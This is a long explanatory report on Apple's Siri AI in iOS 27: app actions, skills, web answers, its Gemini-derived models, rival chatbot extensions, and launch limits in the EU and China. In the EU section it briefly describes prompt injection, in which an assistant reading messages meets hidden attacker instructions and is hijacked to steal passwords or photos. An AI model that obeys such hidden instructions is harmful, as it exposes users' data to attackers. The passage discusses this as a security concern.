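Apps must also be able to pass content to one another. A photo editor may store a picture as a project with layers, which a messaging app cannot read. In notes on Apple's 2026 additions to App Intents, Cassinelli describes a tool that lets developers explain an app's unusual types of content to the system. Unless the picture is converted to a format the messaging app can read, the command can fail at the last step even if the edit succeeds.

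The three actions also differ in how easy they are to undo. A search changes nothing, and the Photos app keeps the original of an edited picture, but the wrong person may read a message before the sender can withdraw it. The best time to ask for confirmation is therefore just before sending, when Siri can show the edited picture and the recipient's name together so the user can catch a mistake from any of the three steps.

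### Trials in 2025 and the state of the software in February 2026

Apple was working on such commands with outside apps well before February. *Apple Tests Voice-First Siri App Intents Ahead of Spring 2026 Launch*, a 2025 summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Apple tested the upgraded framework internally with apps including Uber, Amazon, YouTube, WhatsApp, Threads, Temu and AllTrails. Apple wanted to check that Siri could carry out precise, multi-step commands by voice alone. It made the work a top priority because accuracy problems had caused the earlier delays.

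The same summary described a release in iOS 26.4 that would be staggered by region and by app, so even before the February report, Apple was apparently planning for some apps to join later than others. That would be a sensible precaution, because a mistake in Uber or Amazon can cost money, whereas one in a hiking app wastes a few minutes.

In February 2026 Gurman reported that the most advanced commands were behind schedule and that early support in internal builds of iOS 26.5 was unreliable. He did not say which step tended to fail. Apple had to improve its models if Siri was choosing the wrong actions, or fix the framework and its own apps if apps were returning content that other apps couldn't use. The general complaints about slow and mishandled queries suggest that at least some of the problems were in the models.

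### What Siri could do in apps in September 2026

Siri reaches actions inside apps through the App Toolbox, which runs on the device, but most requests still appear to need an internet connection. In his Ars Technica review of the new Mac system, quoted in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026), Andrew Cunningham reported that most Siri requests failed with the internet switched off. The most likely explanation is that the model that decides how to use the actions usually runs on a server.

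In June, Apple's main examples of in-app actions were drafting an email from scratch and "editing and sharing a set of photos". The second is close to Gurman's find-edit-send command, although Apple did not say whether people could ask for all the steps in one sentence. In September, Apple added the example of someone looking at a sports team's website and asking Siri to add all the upcoming home games to the calendar. This also takes several steps, because Siri has to pick out the home games and create an entry for each one.

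Other companies' apps played a much smaller part. Apple said people could "continue to take action in the apps they already use", such as texting a friend in WhatsApp or playing a book on Audible. Siri could already send WhatsApp messages years before Siri AI. More interesting requests were to follow "soon": drafting an email in Microsoft Outlook, searching for a homework assignment in the note-taking app Notability and adding a restaurant recommendation to the travel app Tripsy. Of the seven apps in the reported 2025 trials, only WhatsApp appears among these examples.

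Whether an app could take part depended mostly on what kind of app it was. Voorhees (2026) explains in *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs* that at launch Siri understood freely worded requests only for actions that fitted one of Apple's schemas, in areas such as calendars, reminders and messages. The developer of an app that fitted no schema, such as a tennis court booking app, could still offer an App Shortcut, a set phrase that includes the app's name. Siri could not respond at all if an action had neither a schema nor an App Shortcut.

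Developers had reason to expect that Siri AI would also work with custom actions. On 8 June, Apple told them that updates to App Intents would let them connect their apps to Siri AI's app actions, personal context and on-screen awareness, in a passage that did not mention schemas. One app developer went through Apple's videos and documentation to find out whether custom actions would work, and called the documentation "ambiguous and at times contradictory" in *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. According to one page, Siri AI would "work better" for actions that support a known schema, which implies that it would also work, though less well, for others.

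Apple had good reason to start with schemas. If every messaging app describes sending in the same way, Apple can train and test Siri on that action once, and the results should carry over to apps not used in training. A fixed list of actions is also much easier to make reliable than an open one, and reliability had been the main problem since 2024.

### Slow and cancelled actions

Editing a photo may take a second, but exporting a long video can take several minutes. The system normally stops an action that has not finished within 30 seconds, according to Cassinelli's notes, so a slow edit in the middle of a command could stop the whole command.

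Apple's 2026 tools include LongRunningIntent, which developers can use to let an action run past the limit by moving it to a Live Activity, the kind of panel that tracks a delivery or taxi on the iPhone's lock screen. They also include CancellableIntent, which lets an action end cleanly when someone stops it. For instance, an app halfway through an export can delete the unfinished file. Cancelling cannot undo steps that have already finished, so an app that has placed an order would need a separate action to cancel it.

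A progress panel helps the person waiting, but when a command has several steps, Siri also has to detect when a slow one finishes so that it can start the next. In a forum thread titled *App Intents*, a developer asked whether an action could acknowledge a request immediately and return its result minutes later, and how Siri chains several actions for a compound request.

### Multi-step commands in practice

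There is much less evidence about chains of actions than about personal context. Reviewers have mostly published examples of Siri answering questions or carrying out single actions, and an independent test of Gurman's find-edit-send command is hard to find.

Pogue tried one task with several steps at a dinner with four friends. He photographed the bill, said "Split the bill", and tapped to show who had eaten what. The phone then calculated each person's total. The feature is useful, but Pogue did the hardest part, matching dishes to people, by hand, so the task is weak evidence of how well Siri chains actions without help.

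Planning a mountain route in July was a better test of interpretation, because Siri turned a loosely worded complaint into a usable route in Maps. But the task involved only one app, and the reviewer could look at the route before driving.

Viticci counted access to apps among Siri AI's advantages, but conceded in his September review that these were "simpler actions" and that the results were not always perfect. He also wanted an "agent mode", in which an assistant works through a long task by itself, and kept using other software for that. Viticci relies on such agents every day, so he expects more than most people do. Still, "simpler actions" fits Apple's own examples, nearly all of which take two or three steps. Ivan Mehta of TechCrunch, whom Tsai also quotes, had barely used Siri for anything beyond timers and alarms and now used it repeatedly for "complex requests", though neither he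 nor Viticci gave a success rate.

Siri is slow even for single actions. Heer thought pausing audio should be instant and remembered the old Siri being at least a little faster. A delay of several seconds is tolerable when Siri is editing and sending photos, but it makes Siri slower than tapping a button for the short tasks people ask for most.

### The developer preview of 3 November 2026

Seven weeks after the release, Apple removed the restriction to schemas, at least for testing. The first betas of iOS 27.3 included a Siri AI Developer Preview. In *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*, Viticci (2026) called it "a major reversal" for an update midway through a yearly cycle. Any app can now offer Siri any action its developer has built. Apple's examples were checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order.

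Developers do this by marking an action as a "tool", which Siri can choose in response to ordinary speech. They can also write "skills", which are instructions for combining several tools. The table compares these with the two older ways of reaching Siri.

| Method | What the developer provides | What the user says | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | An action that fits one of Apple's types | Ordinary speech | Public since September 2026 |
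| App Shortcut | An action and a set phrase | The phrase, with the app's name | Public before Siri AI |
| Tool | Any action, marked as a tool | Ordinary speech | In preview; App Store from spring 2027 |
| Skill | Written instructions for using tools together | A complex request in ordinary speech | In preview; App Store from spring 2027 |

A skill is a text file in Markdown, a simple document format. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex use similar files. According to Apple's documentation, which Viticci quotes, Siri already has information about an app's actions but may need guidance on which to use for each step, in what order, and "what not to do". Viticci found signs in the beta's code that Siri starts with only the names and short descriptions of the available skills. It loads a skill's full instructions when that skill seems relevant, so it does not have to load every app's instructions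 for every request. The skill can then return either a result or a follow-up question.

Apple's sample request is "send my favorite sneakers to my partner" in a particular messaging app. Siri finds the shoes the person marked as a favourite in a shopping app, works out who the partner is, looks them up in Contacts and sends the details. The request has almost the same structure as Gurman's example, without the edit. Siri can now get the shoes from an app that fits none of Apple's schemas.

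Apple wrote three skills of its own for the first beta. One teaches Siri to select and edit text in the Notes app. The other two deal with files, and they explain Siri's tools by comparing them to bash commands, which programmers type to control a computer. Language models are trained on many bash commands, so this is probably an efficient way to explain an unfamiliar tool. Apple also began adding the new abilities to 15 of its apps, including Calendar, Mail, Maps, Photos and Safari. For example, people can ask Siri to archive files they have not opened in over a year. Apple's own apps needed the update, which suggests the schemas had been restricting them too.

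The preview also addresses some of the complaints developers made over the summer. Siri can now find any entity in the Spotlight index, whether or not it fits a schema, which should help the campus app with its building entrances. People will also need to say an app's name less often. *Siri AI Open to "All" Developers* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in which Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac gives the example of someone who is waiting for a ride and says "change the ride address". Siri can identify the app from the Live Activity on the screen.

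Apple limits each app to 40 tools and each skill to a chain of 32 tool calls, according to Voorhees. Private Cloud Compute processes requests that use tools. A chain of 32 calls would need extremely reliable steps. If each call succeeded 99 percent of the time, and one failure spoiled the task, all 32 would succeed only about 72 percent of the time. Finishing 95 percent of such tasks would require each call to succeed about 99.8 percent of the time. Few requests will need anything like 32 calls, though, and a follow-up question can fix some failures.

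Choosing between apps may be harder than following a skill. A phone with 50 apps that each offered 40 tools would have 2,000 possible actions, and several shopping apps might offer to track an order. A skill can distinguish between similar actions within its own app, but its author cannot know which other apps are installed. Voorhees reports that Apple still recommends schemas where they fit, because it has already made sure Siri responds to them.

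Most of the developers Tsai quotes were delighted. Greg Pierce had not expected the change before the next WWDC, and Jordan Morgan was glad to stop squeezing apps "into boxes Apple picked". Anders Borum also wanted a way to offer an action to Siri AI without showing it in Shortcuts, since the two sometimes need different versions. At a recorded session with Apple engineers after WWDC, a developer had asked why the company used fixed schemas instead of skills written in Markdown, and five months later Apple offered both.

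### Other companies' apps and the 2024 promise

*Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reported that developers can test their tools and skills internally, but App Store submissions do not open until spring. Voorhees expects iOS 27.3 in January, judging by past years. That update will let developers customise how information from their apps looks in Siri, but customers who install it will not yet be able to use other companies' tools and skills in App Store apps.

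According to Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026), Apple has yet to publish the final terms of use and the policies for apps that work with Siri AI, so developers are building features without knowing every condition they will have to meet. This matters most for apps that handle purchases. Apple used placing an order as an example, and a shop will want to know who is responsible when Siri orders the wrong thing.

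How much of the 2024 promise remains unmet depends on how strictly it is read. Apple promised hundreds of actions but did not say how many companies would take part or that every kind of app could join. Its June 2026 announcement mentions "even more systemwide app actions" but gives no number, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether Apple had reached hundreds by September. Apple may well have done so if it counts every action in its own apps.

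Apple has largely delivered what customers probably expected for its own apps, but not for other companies' apps. As of early December 2026, people can speak freely to Siri about apps that fit a schema and whose developers have added support for it. For most other apps, they still need a set phrase, if the developer has provided one. The general version will reach the App Store no earlier than spring 2027, almost three years after Apple announced the feature and about a year after iOS 26.4, which was once supposed to include it.

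## Web answers, image generation and the Siri chatbot app

iOS 27 also brought abilities that were not among the three Apple had promised for Siri in 2024. Gurman described them in February 2026, when Apple had not yet announced any of them. A web search tool and an image generator were in internal builds of both iOS 26.4 and iOS 26.5. Apple was also developing Campo, a conversational Siri with its own app, for iOS 27.

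### The hint of a March release

Gurman compared the web search tool to Perplexity, an AI search service, and to the Gemini section of Google's search engine. The tool would answer a question with text, a list of summarised details and links to websites. The image generator used the same engine as Image Playground, Apple's existing app for making pictures.

Both tools were present in iOS 26.4, which Gurman took as a hint that something could still arrive in March. If Apple had meant to release them only in May, it would have had little reason to put them in the earlier update. But neither tool came out in March or May.

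The inference was weak because a later update normally contains the code of the one before it. A tool's presence in both builds shows that Apple had once considered releasing it in March, but not that it still intended to. The three promised features were presumably in internal builds of iOS 26.4 too, since in January Apple still planned to release them in March, but Gurman thought some of them were likely to be delayed.

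The builds also did not show whether the tools were ready. Gurman's sources called the image generator "finicky". The web search tool probably relied on the new Siri's language model to interpret questions and write answers. If so, it would have had the same slowness that testers complained about. That is a guess, but it would explain why Apple held back a tool that Gurman had not described as faulty. Apple had not announced either tool, so it could drop both without breaking a promise.

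### Web answers and pictures in iOS 27

In June, Apple announced that Siri AI could look up current information on the web and write an answer. Apple's examples were when and where to see the next solar eclipse, and when a musician is coming to town. People can ask follow-up questions about almost any response, so someone who asked about the eclipse could then ask how long it will last without naming it again.

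This is close to what Gurman had described, although Apple's announcement mentions only the written answer, not the list or the links. Links let people check an answer that a language model may have got wrong. Any resemblance to Google's search page is only in the format, since Federighi said Siri does not use Google Search as a source of knowledge.

Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reported that Siri AI could answer complex questions in early testing. Viticci was less impressed, probably because he was comparing Siri AI with ChatGPT rather than with the old Siri.

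Image generation changed more between February and September. Gurman had described a tool that used the existing Image Playground engine, but Apple gave Image Playground a new model that runs on Private Cloud Compute. The app can now make photorealistic pictures. Users can edit a picture by describing the change, or by tapping, circling or brushing over an object to move or resize it. They can also choose a picture's proportions and set the picture as a Lock Screen wallpaper or a Contact Poster, the full-screen image that appears with a call.

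Every generated picture carries a hidden watermark from SynthID, Google's technology for identifying AI-generated content. The same family of server models also edits photos. According to MacRumors, the image model handles Spatial Reframing, which shifts the perspective of an existing photo and fills in whatever the camera did not capture.

The September version was therefore probably more than a repaired copy of what employees tested in February. Apple may have replaced the engine because the old one was finicky, or it may have always meant the February tool as a stopgap.

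### From Campo to the Siri app

In February, Gurman reported that Apple wanted Campo to be familiar to ChatGPT users and was testing a separate app for managing earlier conversations. The new Siri would control features across the operating system and find personal data such as files. Apple also planned to use its engine in Mail, Calendar and Safari.

In late March, before Apple had announced anything, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Rumored to Feature All-New Siri App With 'Extensions' Feature* (2026) relayed Gurman's report that the Siri app would have both text and voice modes. Eleven days before WWDC, Bloomberg's *Apple's iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (2026) included illustrations of the interface based partly on information Bloomberg had viewed.

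The app that Apple showed on 8 June matched these reports. *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) described a familiar chatbot layout with a text field, image and file attachments, and a menu of previous conversations. Apple syncs the history through iCloud, so someone can start a conversation on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone, iPad, Apple Watch or Vision Pro. The watch can also suggest returning to a recent conversation.

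Siri's synced history keeps some personal data in storage after Siri has answered. Private Cloud Compute deletes a request once it has sent the answer, but a copy of the conversation remains in the user's iCloud account and can be reopened weeks later. Apple says the syncing is private, but its promise to store nothing covers the servers that compute the answers, not the saved conversations.

People can talk to Siri without opening the app by swiping down from the Dynamic Island, the black area at the top of the screen, on an iPhone or by typing into Spotlight on an iPad or Mac. Apple also added AI features to the three apps that Gurman had named. Siri can draft an email in the tone the user normally takes with that recipient, Calendar can create an event from a typed description, and Safari can group open tabs by topic. Apple presented the Calendar and Safari features as part of Apple Intelligence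 in general, so it is unclear whether they use Siri's engine as Gurman had expected.

### Whose models and whose servers

In January, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Google were discussing whether to run the chatbot on Google's servers. In February, Gurman wrote that Campo would be "powered by Google servers and a more advanced custom Gemini model". Apple's description in June differs on both points, but less than it first appears.

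Gurman was partly right about the servers. Some requests reach machines in Google's data centres, but those machines are part of Private Cloud Compute and Apple controls their software. WinBuzzer's *How Apple Uses Google Gemini Models With Apple Intelligence Private Cloud Compute* (2026) also reported that requests stay on the device or within Private Cloud Compute and do not go to Google for direct processing.

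In the version of their January joint statement that Google published, the two companies also promised that Apple Intelligence would "continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute". At the time, Private Cloud Compute ran on Apple's own chips in its own data centres, so many readers would have concluded that Google's servers were not involved. Five months later, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's cloud, which kept it within the wording of the statement.

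It is harder to judge whether Siri runs on a "custom Gemini model", a phrase that suggests a version of Google's model adapted for Apple. Apple calls the models its own and says it custom-built them "in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026) called them "co-developed with Google", which could fit either description or something in between.

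Subramanya's account of how Apple used Gemini's outputs covered four of the five models but left out the largest, which is the most likely match for the advanced model in Gurman's report.

According to Apple's research blog, quoted by 9to5Mac, all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before Apple specialised them. It is unclear from this whether Apple or Google trained that foundation. If Google did, even the small model on the phone is derived from Gemini. If Apple did, Gemini may have been used only in the later refinement of the models, or at least of four of them. Apple says its training data includes public, licensed and synthetic material but no user data. The synthetic material may include answers from Gemini.

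In January, according to CMOtech, Apple and Google disclosed no financial terms, commercial arrangements or governance, and did not explain how their agreement would affect Apple's other AI partnerships. Apple's press releases of 8 June, including *WWDC26* (2026), do not provide this information either. They also do not give the proportion of Siri requests that go to Google's cloud, which would show how much Siri depends on Google from day to day.

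### Extensions and ChatGPT

With web answers, Siri itself handled much of what it had previously passed to ChatGPT. According to 9to5Mac, Apple originally wanted to offer other outside chatbots alongside ChatGPT, such as Google's Gemini, but did not do so.

In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Apple was planning a more general system called Extensions. Any AI app from the App Store could add support for it and then receive requests from Siri, so Apple would not need a separate deal with each company. MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026) relayed that OpenAI would likely lose its exclusive position and that Apple could earn more from AI subscriptions bought through the App Store.

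The plan grew during the spring. In May, Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) reported that people would also be able to pick outside models for generating and editing text and images. By 5 June, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) had reported that the choice would cover Siri, Writing Tools and Image Playground, where iOS 26 already offered ChatGPT. This choice was separate from Apple's agreement with Google. People could send questions to the Gemini app through Extensions, but Google's contribution to Apple's own models would remain whichever chatbot they chose.

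Apple did not mention Extensions in its keynote three days later. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* reported that the first developer beta still contained underlying support for the feature. The article suggested three likely reasons for the omission: Apple's dispute with the European Union, the threat of a lawsuit from OpenAI, and a wish to let Siri AI establish itself first. All three are guesses, but the last needs the fewest assumptions, because a company that has just rebuilt its assistant has little reason to show people how to use another one.

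ChatGPT remained available in iOS 27 but became less prominent. The Siri app uses Siri by default. Mendes found in June that to use ChatGPT, people had to press and hold the text field, tap "Ask…" and choose it from a menu that offered only Siri and ChatGPT.

By then the partnership was in trouble. On 10 July, Apple sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets while trying to build its own hardware, according to ABC News' *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026). In September, AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had complained about the Siri deal in a court filing. The filing was part of a lawsuit involving SpaceXAI, apparently the one in which Elon Musk's xAI accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring. OpenAI may well have been disappointed, but it also had a legal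 reason to play down the deal, since a deal that brought it little business would be less likely to have harmed a competitor.

Apple did not remove ChatGPT despite these disputes. On the day iOS 27 came out, MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) still referred to the "existing built-in ChatGPT extension". The article covered what pdfu, a pseudonymous developer, had found in the code of iOS 27 and the new Mac system. One mechanism, Model Delegation, allowed Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to appear in Siri the same way ChatGPT did.

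*Siri-Unterbau* (Nicolas, 2026) described another mechanism, which would let an app replace the server model that Siri AI uses. This is a much bigger step than passing on a question, because the outside model would take over work that Siri does with a person's own data. Apple's privacy promise could hardly apply to that model unless it also ran on Private Cloud Compute. Nicolas also pointed out that neither mechanism was open to the public, which the MacRumors headline did not convey.

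In November, Apple opened Siri to more apps. AiSeek's *iOS 27.3 Developer Preview Opens Siri AI Integration to Third-Party Apps* (2026) describes apps that supply Siri with data and actions, but does not mention a choice of chatbot. The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the other company's software does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT extension | Answers a question that the user sends to ChatGPT | In iOS 27 |
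| Extensions for other chatbots | Answers a question that the user sends to Claude, Gemini or another AI app | Code in iOS 27, but not publicly available at release |
| Replacement server model | Does the work of Siri AI's own server model | Code in iOS 27, but not publicly available at release |
| App tools and skills | Carries out actions that Siri chooses | In developer preview since November 2026 |

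Apple has therefore built, but not announced, much of what Bloomberg reported. The code makes a later release plausible, but Apple may instead keep the features for internal testing or abandon them.

### Whether the chatbot made a spring release pointless

Under the January plan, the 2024 features would have come out months before the chatbot. They arrived together in September, which suggests that Apple may have left the features out of the spring updates because it saw no point in finishing a version of Siri it was about to replace. Apple has not given this reason. Rockwell came closest in June, but he talked about the quality of the first version, not its overlap with the chatbot.

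The release dates give the idea some support. If Apple had released the features with iOS 26.4 on 24 March, customers would have had that version for about 25 weeks before iOS 27 replaced it. If Apple had released them with iOS 26.5 on 11 May, customers would have had it for 18 weeks, and Apple would have presented its successor after only four. Each delay made the spring version less useful, but engineers still had to fix the same faults.

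But Apple already knew about this overlap in January and still planned to release both versions. Over the next few weeks, testing uncovered new problems, so these probably caused the first delay, and the approaching chatbot then made a late spring release less attractive. "Pointless" is too strong, because people who had bought an iPhone for these features would have had them four months sooner.

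The chatbot also benefited from the 2024 features. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* found that Siri AI worked best when it drew on what was already on the phone. When the reviewer typed "Black Clover", the name of an anime series, Siri brought up the episode they had most recently been watching on Crunchyroll. Claude and ChatGPT could not do this because they are not built into the iPhone. Without such abilities, the Siri app would have been a late competitor to chatbots that people already used. That explains why Apple wanted the features ready by September, but not why it left them out in May, since features released in May would still have been available when the chatbot arrived.

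## The iOS 27 release by language, region, device and usage limit

On 14 September 2026, Apple released all three features from 2024 together. At first, Siri AI worked only in English. It was unavailable on iPhones in the European Union and on all devices in China, and elsewhere it required a fairly recent device. Apple has since added languages and is testing a daily usage limit for the new assistant.

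### From the first beta to the public release

Developers could install the first beta of iOS 27 on 8 June, the day Apple announced Siri AI. To use the new assistant, they had to join a waitlist in the Siri section of the Settings app, according to Gotechtor, a technology blog. The waitlist was probably meant to let Apple add users gradually and see how its servers handled the load, since it was still extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Siri AI was to come to the Apple Watch in a later beta.

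Some testers never got access to Siri AI. In *iOS 27 beta 3/4*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the owner of an iPhone 15 Pro reported that Siri AI did not turn on in two successive betas. Judging by its logs, the phone had apparently never tried to enrol. The owner had ruled out account and region settings as the cause. Two related complaints in Apple's feedback system each showed more than ten similar reports.

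The public beta came out in the first half of July, and by the 15th Engadget had published a preview whose headline called Siri AI "practical but plain".

At its event on 9 September, Apple introduced the iPhone 18 Pro and said iOS 27 would come out on the 14th. MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* listed the new phones for release on 18 September, so owners of existing models could use Siri AI before anyone could buy an iPhone 18 Pro. A week after the software came out, American customers could start claiming money from the $250 million settlement over the Siri delay. MacRumors put the payment at about $25 for each eligible iPhone, with claims open until 21 December.

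Apple had said in June that even the public version of Siri AI would be a beta. People usually choose to test beta software, but Siri AI came with an ordinary iOS update that customers could install without joining a test programme. The label mainly meant that the assistant was unfinished and might change. Apple still promoted Siri AI prominently, announcing the release under the headline that a "profoundly more capable and personal assistant" was here.

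The beta label also gave Apple some protection if Siri made mistakes. It was reasonable for a product that had failed internal tests for two years, but harder to justify for a feature Apple was using to sell phones, and it didn't help a customer whose assistant sent the wrong photo.

### Updates since September

Two days after the release, Apple started testing iOS 27.2, skipping iOS 27.1. MacRumors' *Everything New in iOS 27.2 Beta 1* (2026) explained that iOS 27.1 was to ship with the iPhone Duo, a folding phone due in October, and that Apple probably skipped it in testing to keep code for the new phone out of sight. The table shows how each version has affected Siri AI.

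| Version | Date in 2026 | What it meant for Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 27 | 14 September | Public release in English |
| iOS 27.1 | October | Came with the iPhone Duo |
| iOS 27.2 | 26 October | More languages; Siri can recall earlier conversations |
| iOS 27.2.1 | 9 November | Security fixes only |
| iOS 27.3 | In beta since early November | Health data, whole web pages, daily limits and the preview of tools for app developers |

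iOS 27.2 put the Duo and other iPhones on the same version. It also let people ask Siri about something it had told them before, such as the name of a restaurant it had recommended, according to MacRumors. Washenko (2026), in *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*, reported that Apple updated all its platforms the same day.

*What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the second beta of iOS 27.3, released on 16 November, gives Siri access to Health app data and to the full text of a page open in Safari. On-screen awareness in Safari is therefore no longer limited to the visible part of a page.

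Apple had not released iOS 27.3 by early December. Voorhees expected it in January, but reports about China point to December.

### Languages

Apple planned to add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October, according to iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026). Christoffel's *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages* (2026) noted that they were already in the first beta of iOS 27.2 on 16 September. Apple announced their release on 26 October, six weeks after the English version. ケータイ Watch's *アップル、日本語対応の「Siri AI」提供開始* (2026) listed the same three features for the Japanese launch that English speakers had received.

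The short gap suggests that the languages were nearly ready in September. Apple may have held them back to test them longer, or to limit the number of people using its servers in the first weeks.

Three of the five new languages are official in EU countries, but iPhone owners in France, Portugal and Spain still could not use them with Siri AI. On phones, the October update mostly helped their speakers in other countries, such as Brazil, Mexico and Canada.

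### Devices

Siri AI requires a device that supports Apple Intelligence. For phones, this means the iPhone 15 Pro and newer models, according to Gotechtor. Apple had listed the iPhone 15 Pro as a supported device in June 2024 and advertised the features with the iPhone 16, so people who bought either phone for the new Siri waited about two years but did not have to buy another phone.

Apple reserved the most powerful on-device abilities for newer hardware. The blog listed the iPhone 17 Pro, the iPhone Air, and iPads with an M4 chip and Macs with an M3 chip that have at least 12GB of memory. The iPhone 16 Pro, Apple's top phone when the company was advertising these features, therefore runs Siri AI without its full on-device version. The most powerful abilities probably depend on the larger of Apple's two on-device models, which needs the extra memory.

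To use Siri AI, an Apple Watch has to be paired with an iPhone that has it. In the autumn, Apple also brought the assistant to a new Apple TV 4K and to HomeView, a display that controls household devices and went on sale on 13 November. MacRumors reported that the first HomePod mini speaker will not support Siri AI.

### The European Union

Apple announced on 8 June that Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU's 27 countries with iOS 27. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places extra duties on large platforms known as gatekeepers. One of these duties requires Apple to give rival assistants access to capabilities on iOS equivalent to Siri's. Apple offers Siri AI on the Mac and Vision Pro in the EU because their operating systems are not gatekeepers (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*).

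EU customers can use Siri AI on a Mac or a Vision Pro, but not on an iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) mentions only the iPhone and iPad systems in its headline, but its text also rules out the watch, because the watch depends on a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. iClarified gave the same list in September.

Apple says EU regulators interpret the DMA as requiring it to give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a device from the day Siri AI launches. It argues that this would be a security risk because a rival assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases and act in any app without the user's continuing control. Apple points out that researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. It proposed launching Siri AI first, then phasing in over 18 months an intermediary called Trusted System Agent,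 through which other assistants could reach the same functions as Siri. The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, refused.

The Commission responded the next day, denying that the DMA was blocking Siri AI and saying the delay was Apple's decision, according to Europa Press' *La Comisión Europea niega que la DMA bloquee Siri AI* (2026). 界面's *欧盟回应苹果Siri AI争议* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said there had been several rounds of contact but Apple had failed to meet the law's requirements. He said Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months.

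The Commission therefore regards what Apple calls a gradual rollout as an exemption. During those months Siri AI would have been on the market while its competitors waited for equal access, and people tend to keep the assistant they start with. The Commission is right that the law does not ban Siri AI. Apple could have launched it by opening the same functions to rivals on the same day. But the DMA was plainly the reason for Apple's choice, since the company offers the same assistant to the same customers on their Macs, where the rule does not apply.

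Apple's security warning is valid because an assistant that reads someone's messages may come across instructions an attacker has hidden in them, and the more it can do, the more damage it can cause. Siri AI faces the same risk, so Apple needs to show that other companies' assistants would be more dangerous with the same access. Apple can test and correct its own assistant but not a competitor's, which is a fair reason to want an intermediary. Apple does not explain in its statement why building one should take 18 months.

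Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, held a video call on 30 June that *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) described as "constructive", but it did not change the situation. In August, a question-and-answer page from the Commission and a very critical post by John Gruber revived the argument over who was to blame. Siri AI was still missing from iPhones and iPads in the EU in mid-October, according to *Apple Intelligence llegará a China con iOS 27.3 tras dos años* (Luis A., 2026), and Apple has given no date for it.

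The dispute also affects developers in the EU, who cannot test Siri AI features for their iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch apps, even if most of their customers live elsewhere.

### China

Apple had not launched any part of Apple Intelligence in China by the time Siri AI came out. China restricts foreign AI technology, so Apple needed Chinese partners and official approval. It received a first clearance in July 2026. In October, China's industry ministry granted permits for Apple to use Alibaba's models on its phones, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). Bloomberg reported the same day that Apple planned a December launch without Siri AI, according to Mendes's *Apple Intelligence reportedly coming to China in December, but without Siri AI* (2026).

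Developers in China got the first Apple Intelligence features in the iOS 27.3 beta at the start of November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence arrives in China via iOS 27.3 developer beta* (2026). MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) then reported that Apple had confirmed a December public release, but did not link to a statement from Apple.

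Chinese customers will get writing tools, photo clean-up, live translation and typed requests to the existing Siri. Alibaba's Qwen model replaces ChatGPT. Siri in China will be close to the version Apple offered elsewhere in December 2024 with iOS 18.2, and will include none of the three features promised that year.

MacDailyNews also reported that requests will go to servers in China instead of Private Cloud Compute, and that iPhones sold in mainland China will download a content filter and keep the Chinese version even when their owners travel abroad. This may help explain why Siri AI is missing, because its hardest requests rely on Private Cloud Compute and on models that Apple built with Google's help. Apple would probably have to rebuild much of the assistant around a Chinese model before applying for approval.

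### Daily limits and paid access

Apple said in June that some features would have daily limits because they use powerful server models. It gave image generation as an example and promised higher limits with most plans for iCloud+, its paid storage service, according to MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* (2026). Cook mentioned "some kind of upgrade possibilities" on a 30 July earnings call but gave no details, according to MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27* (2026).

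On 9 September, five days before the release of iOS 27, an Apple support page listed Siri AI among the features that would have usage limits, along with Image Playground, several photo editing tools, and shortcuts and apps that use Apple's server models. The limits would come "in the future" and could vary with the complexity of a request and the demand on the system. Anyone who reached one would have to wait until the feature became available again, and more access would cost money.

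Details of Siri's usage limits appeared in the second beta of iOS 27.3. Each device gets a free allowance that resets around midnight, and texting, timers and alarms don't count towards it. Requests that draw on personal data can count, for example asking when to leave to arrive somewhere on time, according to IT之家's *苹果iOS 27.3测试版新增Siri AI每日限额，付费订阅iCloud+可提升2~20倍* (2026). Unused requests do not carry over to the next day, and different kinds of feature have separate limits.

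Someone who reaches the daily limit can still set a timer, but Siri will behave much as it did before the rebuild. In *Your iPhone Gets a Daily Siri AI Cap Unless You Pay*, Velasco (2026) expected this to feel like a significant downgrade to people used to conversing with Siri.

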